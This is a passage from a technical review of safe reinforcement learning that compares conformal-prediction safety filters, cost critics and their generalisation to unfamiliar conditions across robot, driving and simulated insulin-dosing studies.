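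The threshold was 0.02 with the camera alone and 0.24 with touch. The researchers then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one.

| Sensors | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: pour allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters came close to the target miss rate, but the camera-only filter did so by rejecting almost everything, and it barely distinguished full bottles from empty ones. With a poor predictor, conformal prediction still limits misses but raises more false alarms.

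The limit applies to the share of dangerous movements that the filter allows, not the share of allowed movements that are dangerous. Across the 100 trials, 7 of the 16 pours that the camera-only filter allowed were spills, compared with 7 of 37 when the filter also used touch.

The 12 percent is also an average over possible sets of recordings. Across sets of 50 spills, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. A lower target needs more recorded failures, because n failures cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). A 1 percent limit therefore requires at least 99.

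Francis-Meretzki and colleagues set their threshold for stopping a robot early from successful runs, so their guarantee limits how often they make the opposite error, which is interrupting a run that would have succeeded.

### Calibrating several safety filters

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) applies conformal prediction to five critics for a simulated car overtaking on a highway. Each critic had its own learned safe policy and predicted a worst-case safety margin, where positive values meant safe. The researchers compared the predicted margin with the margin the safe policy achieved from 10,000 recorded states. They took the 94th percentile of the overestimates and subtracted it from later predictions. The filter handed control to the safe policy when the corrected margin was zero or less.

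| Filter | Correction | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Critic 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Critic 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Critic 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Critic 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Critic 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| All five | – | 4% |

The critics that needed larger corrections also had more violations, even though a larger correction makes the filter intervene sooner. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that critic 2 triggered the switch to its safe policy so early that the policy faced situations it had not trained on.

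The ensemble did about as well as its best members, though with 50 runs per filter, the difference between 2 and 4 percent is a single run. The ordinary controller kept control as long as any one critic rated its next state safe, even if the others disagreed. When none did, the critic with the highest corrected margin took over. One overconfident critic could therefore leave the car in danger.

Changing the switching threshold also changes which states the car visits, so the recorded states no longer match the ones it encounters. Tabbara and colleagues therefore certify the finished system on new runs. If k of N runs fail, the chance that another run is safe is at least (N − k)/(N + 1), averaged over possible test sets. With two failures in 50 runs, that chance is at least 94 percent.

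### Why a changing policy breaks the guarantee

Conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the recorded and new trajectories would not change their joint probability. New kinds of failure violate this assumption. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a warning system for a simulated drone. The system compares the drone's state with 25 recorded failures and, in its main version, with safe states too. When the recordings covered collisions on both sides of the room, the miss rate stayed near the 5 percent target even if collisions on one side became more common. When they covered only one side, the miss rate rose as collisions on the other side became more common.

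A better policy can have the same effect. The original drone controller collided in 52 percent of test flights. When Feldman and colleagues made it steer around the region the warning system had flagged, it still collided in 32 percent, mostly near the corners of obstacles. The new collisions happened outside the flagged region, where the system gave no warning.

Another version left the controller unchanged until an alert, then followed a recorded safe flight. This kept the warnings calibrated up to the first alert, and collisions fell to 14 percent. A Recovery RL critic with a fixed threshold of 0.1 had a collision rate of 50 percent. However, it had only 25 unsafe examples and no further training, so this result is weak evidence about the full method.

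An agent in training changes its policy repeatedly. Recalibrating after every update would require new failures each time, at least eight for a 12 percent miss rate. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) instead widens the old safety margin q to

q + β · (size of the policy change),

where β limits how much a change in the policy can increase the prediction error. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a similar allowance. Both need a valid bound on the effect of a policy change, and a large update can make the margin too wide to be useful.

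*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how much more likely a new policy can make any action. If the limit is a factor of 2, a 1 percent chance of a violation in one decision can rise to at most 2 percent. If the limit applied separately to each of ten decisions in a row, the chance of a particular sequence of actions could grow by a factor of 1,024.

That method controls risk only on average. An average limit of 5 percent would allow one policy in ten to have a 50 percent risk if the others had none. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for a stronger guarantee that limits the chance of deploying any policy whose risk is too high. They reweight past data to reflect how each policy collected it, then add a margin for the largest likely underestimate among all candidate policies. The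 guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only as the amount of data grows without bound. Early in training, the agent has the least data to support the guarantee, and its policy changes fastest.

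## How well critics and policies hold up in unfamiliar conditions

Recalibration works only while new failures resemble the recorded ones. A deployed agent will eventually meet conditions that its training didn't include, and how well its critic works then depends largely on what has changed.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

Papers that test agents on "unseen" conditions can mean quite different things. For the car that has learned to brake for a wall, the term could cover any of these:

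- A known hazard in a new place. The wall stands at the end of a different street, but it looks the same and the brakes work as before.
- A known hazard with a new appearance or new dynamics. Someone has painted the wall another colour, or the road is icy.
- A new kind of hazard. The street ends at a canal, and the car has trained only with walls.

Putting a wall in a new street tests whether a car's critic learned about walls or memorised streets. Repainting the wall tests whether the critic still recognises it. On ice the car needs longer to stop, so even a critic that recognises the wall perfectly can predict the danger too late. The critic has no examples of canals, and nothing in its training marks water as harmful, so a canal tests its response to a new kind of hazard. Success in one of these tests is weak evidence of success in the others.

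### Lava in new places

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of known hazards in new places. The agents moved around a five-by-five grid with one goal and one cell of lava. The lava always looked and behaved the same, and only the layout changed. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping into the lava, and 0 for running out of time. The researchers counted stepping into the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure.

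A standard DQN agent could perform perfectly on its training layouts and still walk into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 layouts. Averaging the predictions of nine separately trained networks was one of two changes that made this much rarer. In one new layout, a single network gave the step into the lava the highest value, but the average of the nine did not.

The other was a blocking classifier, trained on recorded actions to predict whether the next step would be a catastrophe. It rejected dangerous actions one by one until it found an acceptable one. If it rejected every action, the episode ended. With more than 100 training layouts, agents with the classifier solved fewer new layouts than the plain DQN, possibly because of false alarms.

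Averaging several agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. On new levels, averaging the five led to about as many catastrophes as using a single agent, and slightly fewer for the smallest set.

The researchers suspect that timing explains the difference. In the grid, the fatal action comes one step before the lava. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, with no way to change course. The researchers did not try the blocking classifier in CoinRun, where it would have been of little use because it is a cost model that evaluates only the next step. An agent in mid-air above lava is already inside the backward reachable tube, which a cost critic is meant to detect.

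The five agents' value functions were tested to see whether they could predict a fall into lava, so that the agent could call for human help. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the disagreement among the five value functions improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, or when agents had trained on more levels. The agent is usually already in the air one step before it hits the lava, so the best predictions came too late to prevent the fall.

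Ju and colleagues' four-legged robot faced a known hazard, falling, under new dynamics. They report that critics with longer horizons were more likely to overfit the training conditions, which helps explain why their filter became too cautious at 50 steps. The further ahead a critic predicts, the more it depends on the ground and the robot's later actions being similar to those in training.

### A critic that reports its evidence

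A critic might perform better in unfamiliar conditions if it also indicated when a prediction is based on little data. Shithil and Liu (2026) built such a critic for robot arms in *SEVI*. It learns from the same discounted targets as the Recovery RL critic, but its network has four outputs instead of one.

The first output, m, is the predicted risk on a log-odds scale, where 0 means 50 percent. The second, ν, measures how much evidence supports m, much like a number of observations. The other two, α and β, describe how noisy the targets are. The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the estimated mean:

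σ² = β / ( ν(α − 1) ).

Suppose two actions both have α = 3, β = 2 and m = −1, which is a risk of 27 percent. The uncertainty is 0.1 for an action with ν = 10 and 1 for an action with ν = 1.

The training loss falls as the network assigns higher probability to the observed targets, and it includes a penalty proportional to |z − m|(2ν + α), where z is the target in log-odds, m is the network's prediction and ν is the strength of evidence it outputs. With α = 3, the error |z − m| is multiplied by 23 at ν = 10 but only by 5 at ν = 1, so the network learns to output a lower ν where it is often wrong. The loss is computed only on recorded data, so it does not force ν to be low for inputs unlike any in that data.

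A recovery policy takes over if either the predicted risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. For inserting a USB plug, the thresholds were 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. In the example, the robot would carry out the first action but switch to the recovery policy instead of carrying out the second, although the two actions have equal predicted risks. Shithil and Liu set the thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, then kept them fixed.

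To check that the uncertainty reflects missing data, the researchers trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 failures from one spot where the plug got stuck. On 50 further failures at that spot, the uncertainty was lower for critics trained on more data. The measure therefore responds to sparse data about a known failure, but this test doesn't show how it behaves for other kinds of failure.

### How much accuracy the shift cost

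Shithil and Liu tested the critic on three tasks. In two simulations, an arm pulled the middle block out of a stack or carried a nut to a peg. In the third task, a physical arm inserted a USB plug into a slot on a motherboard. For the shifted tests, they moved the camera and the stack, changed the positions of the nut and peg, and placed new objects and differently arranged cables around the USB slot. The definition of a violation stayed the same, so these tests cover known hazards in new places and with a new appearance.

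The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsafe runs a critic flags and the share of safe runs it does not flag. Guessing would score 0.5. The standard critic follows SQRL. The last two columns show the errors of the full SEVI critic.

| Task | Conditions | Standard critic | Ensemble of five | SEVI, risk only | SEVI | Unsafe runs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
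| Block | Familiar | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 8% | 6% |
| Block | Shifted | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 27% | 12% |
| Nut | Familiar | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 34% | 17% |
| Nut | Shifted | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 52% | 17% |
| USB | Familiar | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 18% | 14% |
| USB | Shifted | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 43% | 9% |

SEVI was the most accurate critic in every row, but its accuracy still fell in unfamiliar conditions, by 0.13 on the block task and 0.10 on the USB task. The standard critic's accuracy fell by 0.19 and 0.12. SEVI already had much of its lead in familiar conditions.

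The USB errors are more worrying than the average suggests. Under shift, SEVI missed 43 percent of unsafe runs, up from 18 percent, while its false alarm rate fell from 14 percent to 9 percent. If unfamiliar surroundings reliably raised the uncertainty, the critic should have flagged more of the safe runs. Yet the surroundings did change the network's internal features, which were more than 8.5 units from the centre of the familiar data by the researchers' measure, compared with an average of about 1.2 for familiar runs.

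Without the uncertainty test, SEVI's critic did about as well under shift as the standard one. But the test can't explain the whole difference between this version and the full one, which had fewer false alarms on all three tasks, for example 9 percent instead of 36 on the shifted USB task. A critic that raises an alarm for high risk or high uncertainty flags every run that it would flag for high risk alone, so adding the test can't reduce false alarms. The two versions must have differed in something else as well, perhaps the risk threshold.

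SEVI's calibration on the USB task worsened less under shift than its detection of unsafe runs. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.09 and its Brier score from 0.04 to 0.07. The ensemble's errors under shift were much larger, at 0.30 and 0.19, though both had been worse in familiar conditions.

An unfamiliar scene is unlikely to improve an ensemble's calibration, and the apparent improvement may instead reflect a drop in how common the cases to detect were. SEVI's average precision, a measure of how many flagged cases are correct, fell from 0.96 to 0.39, although its ability to rank cases slightly improved. That pattern is typical when the cases to detect become rarer. Rarity also makes Brier scores look better, so the calibration figures for the two conditions are not directly comparable.

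### Fewer accidents while learning

Shithil and Liu also counted unsafe events while robots learned the tasks. The methods with a critic all used the same recovery policy, so they differed only in when that policy took over. The table shows the average number of events per training run. Each USB run was a three-hour session on the physical arm.

| Method | Block | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety check | 270 | 450 | 56 |
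| Standard critic | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| SEVI, risk only | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| SEVI | 154 | 310 | 15 |

On the USB task, SEVI had 57 percent fewer unsafe events than the standard critic, and the trained policy succeeded in 83 percent of attempts, compared with 68 percent. The improvement on the nut task was only 13 percent, which is consistent with the critics' poor accuracy on that task.

These counts come from training in the ordinary set-up, without the new objects, cables and camera positions. This training still involves a milder form of unfamiliarity, because a learning policy keeps trying actions that the recorded data cover poorly. The 43 percent miss rate is a reason to doubt that SEVI would prevent as many accidents in the rearranged scenes.

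### The same limits in a different body

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, changed the dynamics, whereas rearranging a robot arm's scene does not change how the arm responds to commands. In their simulator, an agent recommends insulin doses and meals to people with diabetes every five minutes. Blood glucose should stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). These limits are the same for everyone, but the dose that pushes glucose below 70 depends on how strongly a person responds to insulin, which the agent cannot observe directly.

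Kwon and colleagues trained eight constrained algorithms on a single patient from each of nine groups. Each group combined an age range (children, adolescents or adults) with a condition (type 1 diabetes, type 2 treated with an insulin pump, or type 2 without a pump). They then tested the policies on the other nine patients in each group without further training. The table gives the percentage of time in the safe range.

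| Algorithm | Training patient | New patients | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 |
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.4 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 |

On new patients, seven algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range, or roughly two to three hours a day. PCPO had no comparable performance to lose, because it never learned to control even its training patient. The other seven all met the benchmark's example standard on the training patient, with more than 80 percent of time in range and a clinical risk index below 5, but none met it on new patients. The choice of algorithm also mattered less on new patients, where the seven scores were within 4 points of each other, compared with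 almost 7 on the training patient.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret than its existence, because some of the new patients may be harder to control than the one used for training. To separate this effect from poor generalisation, the researchers would have had to train policies on the new patients too and see how well those performed. Training on one patient is also a severe test, which they chose because data about real patients are scarce.

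Test episodes were also longer than training episodes, lasting seven simulated days instead of one, which gave small errors more time to build up. But Kwon and colleagues state that their results for the training patients also come from seven-day episodes, so length alone can't explain the drop.

This benchmark tests only policies. The eight algorithms estimate future cost during training to improve the policy, but only the policy runs afterwards. The drop therefore doesn't show whether a cost critic would have predicted the danger in a new patient. There is reason to doubt it, because a critic with the same inputs would have learned what a given reading and dose led to in one patient.

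### Forecasting each patient's glucose

Kwon and colleagues added a safety filter that does not use a cost critic to recover some of the lost safety. A learned model forecasts glucose for the next two hours under each of the policy's most likely recommendations. The model adapts to a patient by fitting a weighted mix of typical glucose curves to that patient's recent data. The filter makes a recommendation less likely if the forecast rises too high or drops below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit.

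The filter adjusts the policy's probabilities instead of forbidding actions. Its mildest setting makes a flagged recommendation about 150 times less likely relative to the others. Below 60 mg/dL, it strongly favours a rescue meal over insulin. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where glucose is getting low, it switches the forecasts off and the base policy acts without them, because small forecast errors in that range had led to repeated, unnecessary corrections.

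The table shows how many percentage points of time in range the filter added on new patients.

| Patients | Average of eight algorithms | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4.5 | −0.2 (CUP) | 8.1 (PPO-Lagrangian) |
| Type 2 with pump | 7.8 | 2.0 (PCPO) | 14.2 (PPO-Lagrangian) |
| Type 2 without pump | 4.4 | 0.7 (TRPO-Lagrangian) | 11.8 (CRPO) |

For PPO-Lagrangian and CPO in type 2 patients with a pump, the gain was larger than the algorithm's average loss. The filter made little difference for PCPO, because it can only choose among actions that the policy already considers, and PCPO's were poor. Type 2 patients without a pump spent slightly more time in range under three algorithms, but their glucose varied more. Kwon and colleagues suggest that rescue meals caused the added variability by raising glucose suddenly.

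A simpler filter with fixed rules often did more harm than good. With PPO-Lagrangian in type 1 patients, it cut low-glucose events from 13.3 to 3.5 percent but raised high-glucose events from 2.0 to 14.2 percent, and time in range fell from 78.7 to 73.2 percent. The rules reacted only to current values, so they pushed patients from low glucose towards high glucose.

Kwon and colleagues prove that a permitted action is probably safe if the model's forecasts rarely overestimate glucose by more than the 10 mg/dL margin. In their test of how well the model adapts to individuals, its average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 mg/dL for children with type 1, so the condition is unlikely to hold for those children. Adapting to the individual reduced the error by only 1 to 10 percent, so most of the filter's benefit must come from something else, such as having a forecast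 at all, even an unadapted one, or the filter's fixed limits on insulin.

### A hazard missing from the data

In all these tests, training included the type of harm that the agent later had to avoid. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a case where it did not. A simulated car has to stay out of a grey circle and a purple rectangle. Its safety filter learns from futures predicted by a world model, and the model's training data contain no car entering the rectangle. When the model simulates the car driving in, the next predicted image shows the car somewhere else, unharmed. A critic trained on such futures learns to rate the rectangle as safe.

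Their method, UNISafe, treats ignorance itself as a failure. Several networks predict the next internal state of the world model, and their disagreement gives an uncertainty u. The safety margin, which is negative for a failure, becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ℓ(z) is the margin for known failures in state z, ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive constant. If ε is 0.5, κ is 1 and u is 0.8, the margin is at most −0.3, however safe the imagined state looks. The networks judge the step and not its predicted result, because the model tends to replace an unfamiliar result with a familiar one.

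SEVI compares the uncertainty of each proposed action with a threshold. UNISafe also plans ahead to avoid states from which it would inevitably enter unfamiliar conditions. Seo and colleagues report that UNISafe prevented failures in three camera-based tasks despite gaps in the training data. One was the block-stacking game Jenga, where the training data doesn't include most of the ways the tower can fall.

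Conformal prediction sets ε from calibration data that contain only familiar steps, because there are no recordings of hazards that nobody has met. The guarantee therefore limits how often the filter wrongly flags a familiar step, but it doesn't limit how many new hazards the filter misses.

A filter can be too pessimistic if its training data lack a way to escape, rather than a danger as in the purple rectangle example. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a world model on data from a car that only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter rated a state as unsafe if the car could avoid a collision only by turning right.

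Avoiding the unfamiliar is also different from recognising harm. A filter like UNISafe would keep a robot away from a harmless new object as firmly as from a dangerous one. It could also miss a harm that is easy to predict but was never labelled as a failure. If a robot's training data included many cups falling off tables, and nobody had labelled those falls as failures, the networks' predictions of the next fall would closely match, and the filter would let the robot push the cup.

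## What lets knowledge of a hazard carry over to a new setting

A cost critic's prediction combines what counts as harm, how the agent moves, and what its policy usually does. Ray and colleagues conjecture that knowledge of what to avoid transfers well. This is plausible for the harm itself, since a wall is equally solid whether the road is icy or dry. But the critic doesn't store the harm separately from the other two components, so a change in the brakes or the policy can make the whole prediction wrong.

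### Learning a constraint from safe driving

Inverse constraint learning infers a constraint from demonstrations by an expert who respects it, without needing labels for unsafe states. The algorithm trains a policy on the same task without the constraint, then looks for states that this policy visits and the expert avoids. For example, if a driver goes around a group of trees when driving straight would be quicker, the driver is probably avoiding the trees.

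Qadri and colleagues prove what such an algorithm recovers. In the simplest version, a classifier compares how often the unconstrained policy and the expert visit each state s:

ĉ(s) = log( ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s) ).

A state that the expert and the policy visit equally often scores 0, and one that the policy visits twice as often scores 0.69. If the policy visits a state that the expert never does, the score is infinite and the state becomes forbidden. A safe expert never hits a tree, and never drives towards one too fast to stop or turn away. Both kinds of state get an infinite score, so the algorithm recovers the backward reachable tube instead of the failure set. It can't learn from safe demonstrations where in the tube the trees are.

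The proof assumes that the expert sometimes visits every state outside the tube. Real experts never visit some of these states, and the algorithm forbids those too. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), which uses the result to train safety filters, notes that this makes the learned constraint more conservative than the true one.

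Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car driving around a circular obstacle. Speed control and turning rate were limited to 1.5 in an agile version of the car and 0.7 in a sluggish one. With about 200 demonstrations in various tasks, the learned constraints looked similar to tubes computed by a standard numerical method. The agile car's tube was barely larger than the obstacle. Earlier studies mostly used agile systems, which may explain why researchers thought they were recovering the obstacle itself. The comparison with the tubes was visual, and the paper's numerical scores measure agreement with the obstacle instead.

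### The same wall on ice

A car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres. On ice that limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres.

Suppose a filter learns its boundary from drivers on a dry road and then runs on ice. It starts full braking 25 metres from the wall, and the car hits the wall at

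√(20² − 2 · 2 · 25) = 17.3 metres per second.

The filter's boundary was exact for a dry road, and the wall hadn't moved. A boundary learned on ice is instead too cautious on a dry road. At 50 metres from the wall, it limits the car to 14 metres per second, although the car could stop in time from 28.

The result is different if an engineer treats the learned constraint as a new failure set and retrains the policy on ice. To stay out of the dry-road tube, the policy has to learn to brake 100 metres before the wall, which it would need to do anyway. The dry-road tube lies inside the ice tube, which a safe policy on ice never enters, so forbidding the dry-road tube rules out no safe policy. Performance suffers only when the constraint moves from a less agile system to a more agile one. Qadri and colleagues argue that moving a constraint from a moderately agile system to a less agile one makes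 the policy too cautious, but this doesn't follow from their ordering of the tubes.

Qadri and colleagues propose, but have not tested, learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. In the braking example, the overlap at 20 metres per second is the last 25 metres, so the ice data add nothing to the dry-road constraint. The overlap is more useful when the systems have different weaknesses. A car that steers well but brakes badly gets trapped in different states from one that brakes well but barely steers, and the states where both are trapped lie closer to the obstacle. The overlap matches the failure set exactly only if, from each state outside that set, at least one of the systems can escape.

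Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics. Rules may be one way to describe a constraint more abstractly. *ILCL* (2025) infers constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold and when, and reports an average violation rate of 7.8 percent after transferring the constraints to new environments.

### Predicting the steps to the next cost

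Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, try to make predictions depend less on the current policy. Their steps-to-cost model predicts how many steps remain before the agent reaches an unsafe state. In navigation tasks, it assigns a probability to each four-step range up to a horizon of 80 steps, and the end of the scale stands for no violation. The algorithm labels each state by what happened later in the episode. The data come from many past policies, although the buffer discards the oldest data when it is full.

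The agent receives these probabilities as an extra input and learns how to use them, so no threshold blocks an action. The distribution also distinguishes a certain but distant violation from an unlikely immediate one, whereas a discounted critic can give both the same value.

A model trained on data from several policies averages their behaviour, so its predictions still depend on which policies supplied the data. In the corridor example, the cautious policy has a 0.8 percent chance of reaching the hazard and the reckless one has a 73 percent chance. If each policy supplied half the runs, the model would predict a 37 percent chance, which is badly wrong for both.

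Mani and colleagues use Island Navigation, a small grid world, to show why such information might help. The agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, which ends the episode with a penalty. A plain DQN agent learned low values for every cell, safe or not. It soon stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start. When the researchers told the agent its distance to the nearest water, it learned low values beside the water and higher values further away, and it found the goal. The researchers supplied the exact distance, so the experiment shows the benefit of perfect safety information, not of the learned model.

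The learned model did help in larger tasks. Over five runs on Safety Gym's Goal task, adding it to CPO raised the return from 6.3 to 11.6. Cost during training fell from 1.61 to 1.49 per 100 steps, still above the budget of 1 per 100. In simulated driving, CPO's success rate rose from 9 to 47 percent, though the rate varied widely between runs.

Another comparison supports using past policies. CPO did not improve when given a single probability of a violation under its current policy, probably because its cost critic already supplied similar information. It did improve when given a distribution over steps, and it improved more when the model also learned from earlier policies.

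To test transfer, the researchers trained the model on PointButton1, where the robot presses buttons, and then moved it to PointGoal1, where the robot drives to a goal. The two tasks normally have different sensor inputs, so they merged the lidars into one that gives the distance and type of the nearest object.

A new CPO agent using the frozen transferred model learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than plain CPO. A model trained from scratch on the Goal task gave better final performance, because the costly states are distributed differently in the two tasks. Fine-tuning the transferred model matched that final performance and met the limit sooner. The frozen model also sped up learning under cost limits it had not been trained with.

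Transfer from the Button task to the Goal task tests the model on a new arrangement of known hazards. The circles that produce cost in Goal also appear in Button, along with moving obstacles and wrong buttons. Transfer from Goal to Button would have been a harder test, because the robot would have met hazards that were not in the model's training data. The model also can't detect dangers beyond its horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track to an unsafe state, where the model rates the start as safe although the agent can no longer turn back.

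### Showing the robot what to avoid

A user can also specify the hazard after training. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user gives the robot an image of an outcome to avoid, and a single safety filter adapts to it without retraining.

The filter uses a world model that converts camera images into internal states. A second network, the projector, maps these states to vectors and compares them by cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. A state counts as a failure if its similarity to the user's image of a hazard reaches a threshold. The filter's critic takes the current state and the user's image as input and predicts how close the robot will come to that failure if it does its best to stay away. During training, the algorithm picks random images from the world model's data and treats each as a possible hazard.

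Conformal prediction sets the threshold from pairs of images that people consider similar enough to count as the same failure. The user can therefore change the safety distance without retraining the critic. In a simulated driving task, thresholds set for 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, plus a small margin, kept the car an average of 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres away at its closest point.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the driving filter with one trained for a single fixed hazard. They tested the adaptable filters on 50 different hazard images. The table gives balanced accuracy at separating safe from unsafe states, and the share of 250 safe starting points from which the fallback policy avoided failure.

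| Filter | Balanced accuracy | Stayed safe |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 0.97 | 91% |
| AnySafe | 0.94 | 92% |
| AnySafe trained on nine representative hazards | 0.85 | 90% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 0.76 | 84% |

The variety of hazards in training clearly affected how well knowledge of a hazard carried over to a new setting. The projector also affected this, because similarity between the world model's own states predicted danger poorly.

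The researchers also tested a physical robot arm that swept small objects across a table. They replayed 30 recorded movements that pushed the objects towards a forbidden region, and the filter kept the objects at least the minimum distance away in more than 98 percent of states. In another test, the user's image showed a region that lay between two others, and the researchers had trained a separate fixed filter for each of those two. AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the fixed filters did.

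In these experiments, the new hazard was always a new location. The projector trained on the positions of the car or the objects, so nothing trained it to represent other differences between images. With other training labels, the same design could handle a familiar event that someone later declares harmful. For example, a user could show an image of a fallen cup to a robot whose data contained many unlabelled falls. The design may not handle a completely unfamiliar hazard, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that the world model has seen the user's image in training.

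AnySafe separates the definition of failure from the dynamics, unlike inverse constraint learning. But its critic still relies on the world model to predict how the robot moves. If that model was trained only on dry roads, a car given a picture of a wall to avoid would still brake too late on ice.

### Adapting from recent episodes

Some agents can learn about a new setting while their network weights stay fixed. In-context reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks and gives it a record of its recent episodes as input, so its behaviour can change as the record grows. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a cost check to such an agent. The paper cites the loss of safety on unseen simulated diabetes patients as a reason not to rely on training alone.

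An encoder summarises the current state and the record, and several cost critics predict the remaining cost of each candidate action. The shield uses the highest prediction, Q⁺. It then multiplies the action's weight by

exp( −max{ 0, Q⁺ − B } ),

where B is the cost budget left in the episode. Suppose B is 2 and three actions have predicted costs of 1.5, 3 and 5. Their factors are 1, 0.37 and 0.05. If the original policy chose them with probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 percent, the new probabilities are 50, 46 and 4 percent. The agent would still choose an action that it expects to exceed the budget half the time. The researchers also tried rejecting such actions outright, but this reduced cost only slightly and not in every task.

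In three tasks, the agent had no sensor for obstacles or goals. It trained with both near the centre of the area and then had to find them near the edges. The other two tasks gave simulated walking robots new target speeds from the same range as in training. The table shows how adding the shield to SCARED, the base agent, changed results over a range of budgets and 100 test tasks per environment.

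| Task | What was new | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | Positions | +54% | −44% |
| SafetyPoint | Positions | +36% | −2% |
| SafetyCar | Positions | +10% | −1% |
| SafetyAnt | Target speed | +31% | −74% |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | Target speed | −39% | −81% |

The shield reduced cost only slightly for the Point and Car robots, but its effect changed over time. In a separate test that followed successive episodes, both robots initially incurred more cost with the shield than without it. From episode 3 onwards, the Point robot's cost was lower than SCARED's, averaging 25 percent less. These agents can't see an obstacle, so they have to learn its position from the cost of running into it. With a canal, they would learn this too late, after falling in.

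In HalfCheetah, the agent was safer but much less successful. Kwon and colleagues found that this task's world model had the largest prediction errors of the five, which may have made the critics too pessimistic. In the other tasks, the shield mostly met the budget, except when the budget was close to zero and even a small error could cause a violation.

The Point and Car tests involve known hazards in new positions. But an agent that locates danger from recorded costs does not need to recognise what an obstacle looks like, so the method might also handle some new kinds of hazard. The environment would have to keep returning a cost after deployment, and the encoder would have to handle a pattern of costs unlike those in its training. Neither the tests nor the paper's theory covers new kinds of hazard. The theory bounds how far the predicted safety margin can shrink in one step, given the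 errors of the critic and the world model, and both errors could grow in an unfamiliar setting.

### Warnings from a vision-language model

A model trained on images from many sources might recognise dangers that an agent has never encountered. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, tried to make use of this with CLIP, a network that scores how well a text matches an image. During training, their system used CLIP to compare camera images with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They did not update CLIP's weights.

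The method, VLM-Safe-RL, adds CLIP's signals to PPO-Lagrangian in two places. Images that match descriptions of safe driving earn a small reward bonus, and the average match with descriptions of danger enters the update of the Lagrange multiplier:

λ ← λ + η₁( J_C − d ) + η₂( c̄ − τ ).

Here c̄ is the average danger score, τ is a reference level, and η₁ and η₂ are step sizes. CLIP was meant to detect danger before a collision, so that the penalty could rise earlier.

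The June 2026 paper reported that the method helped in one of three driving settings said to be held out from training. By September, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, had found that all the test scenarios came from the training pool. The simulator divided each requested scenario number by the pool size and used the remainder, so with a pool of 10,000, scenario 10,007 was scenario 7 again. The researchers then ran a more careful evaluation, with fixed traffic and a fresh simulator for each drive, but still on scenarios from the pool. The table shows how many drives ended with a total cost more than four times the budget.

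| Setting | June: without / with CLIP | September: without / with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% / 35% | 14.0% / 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% / 26% | 26.0% / 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% / 31% | 31.6% / 19.4% |

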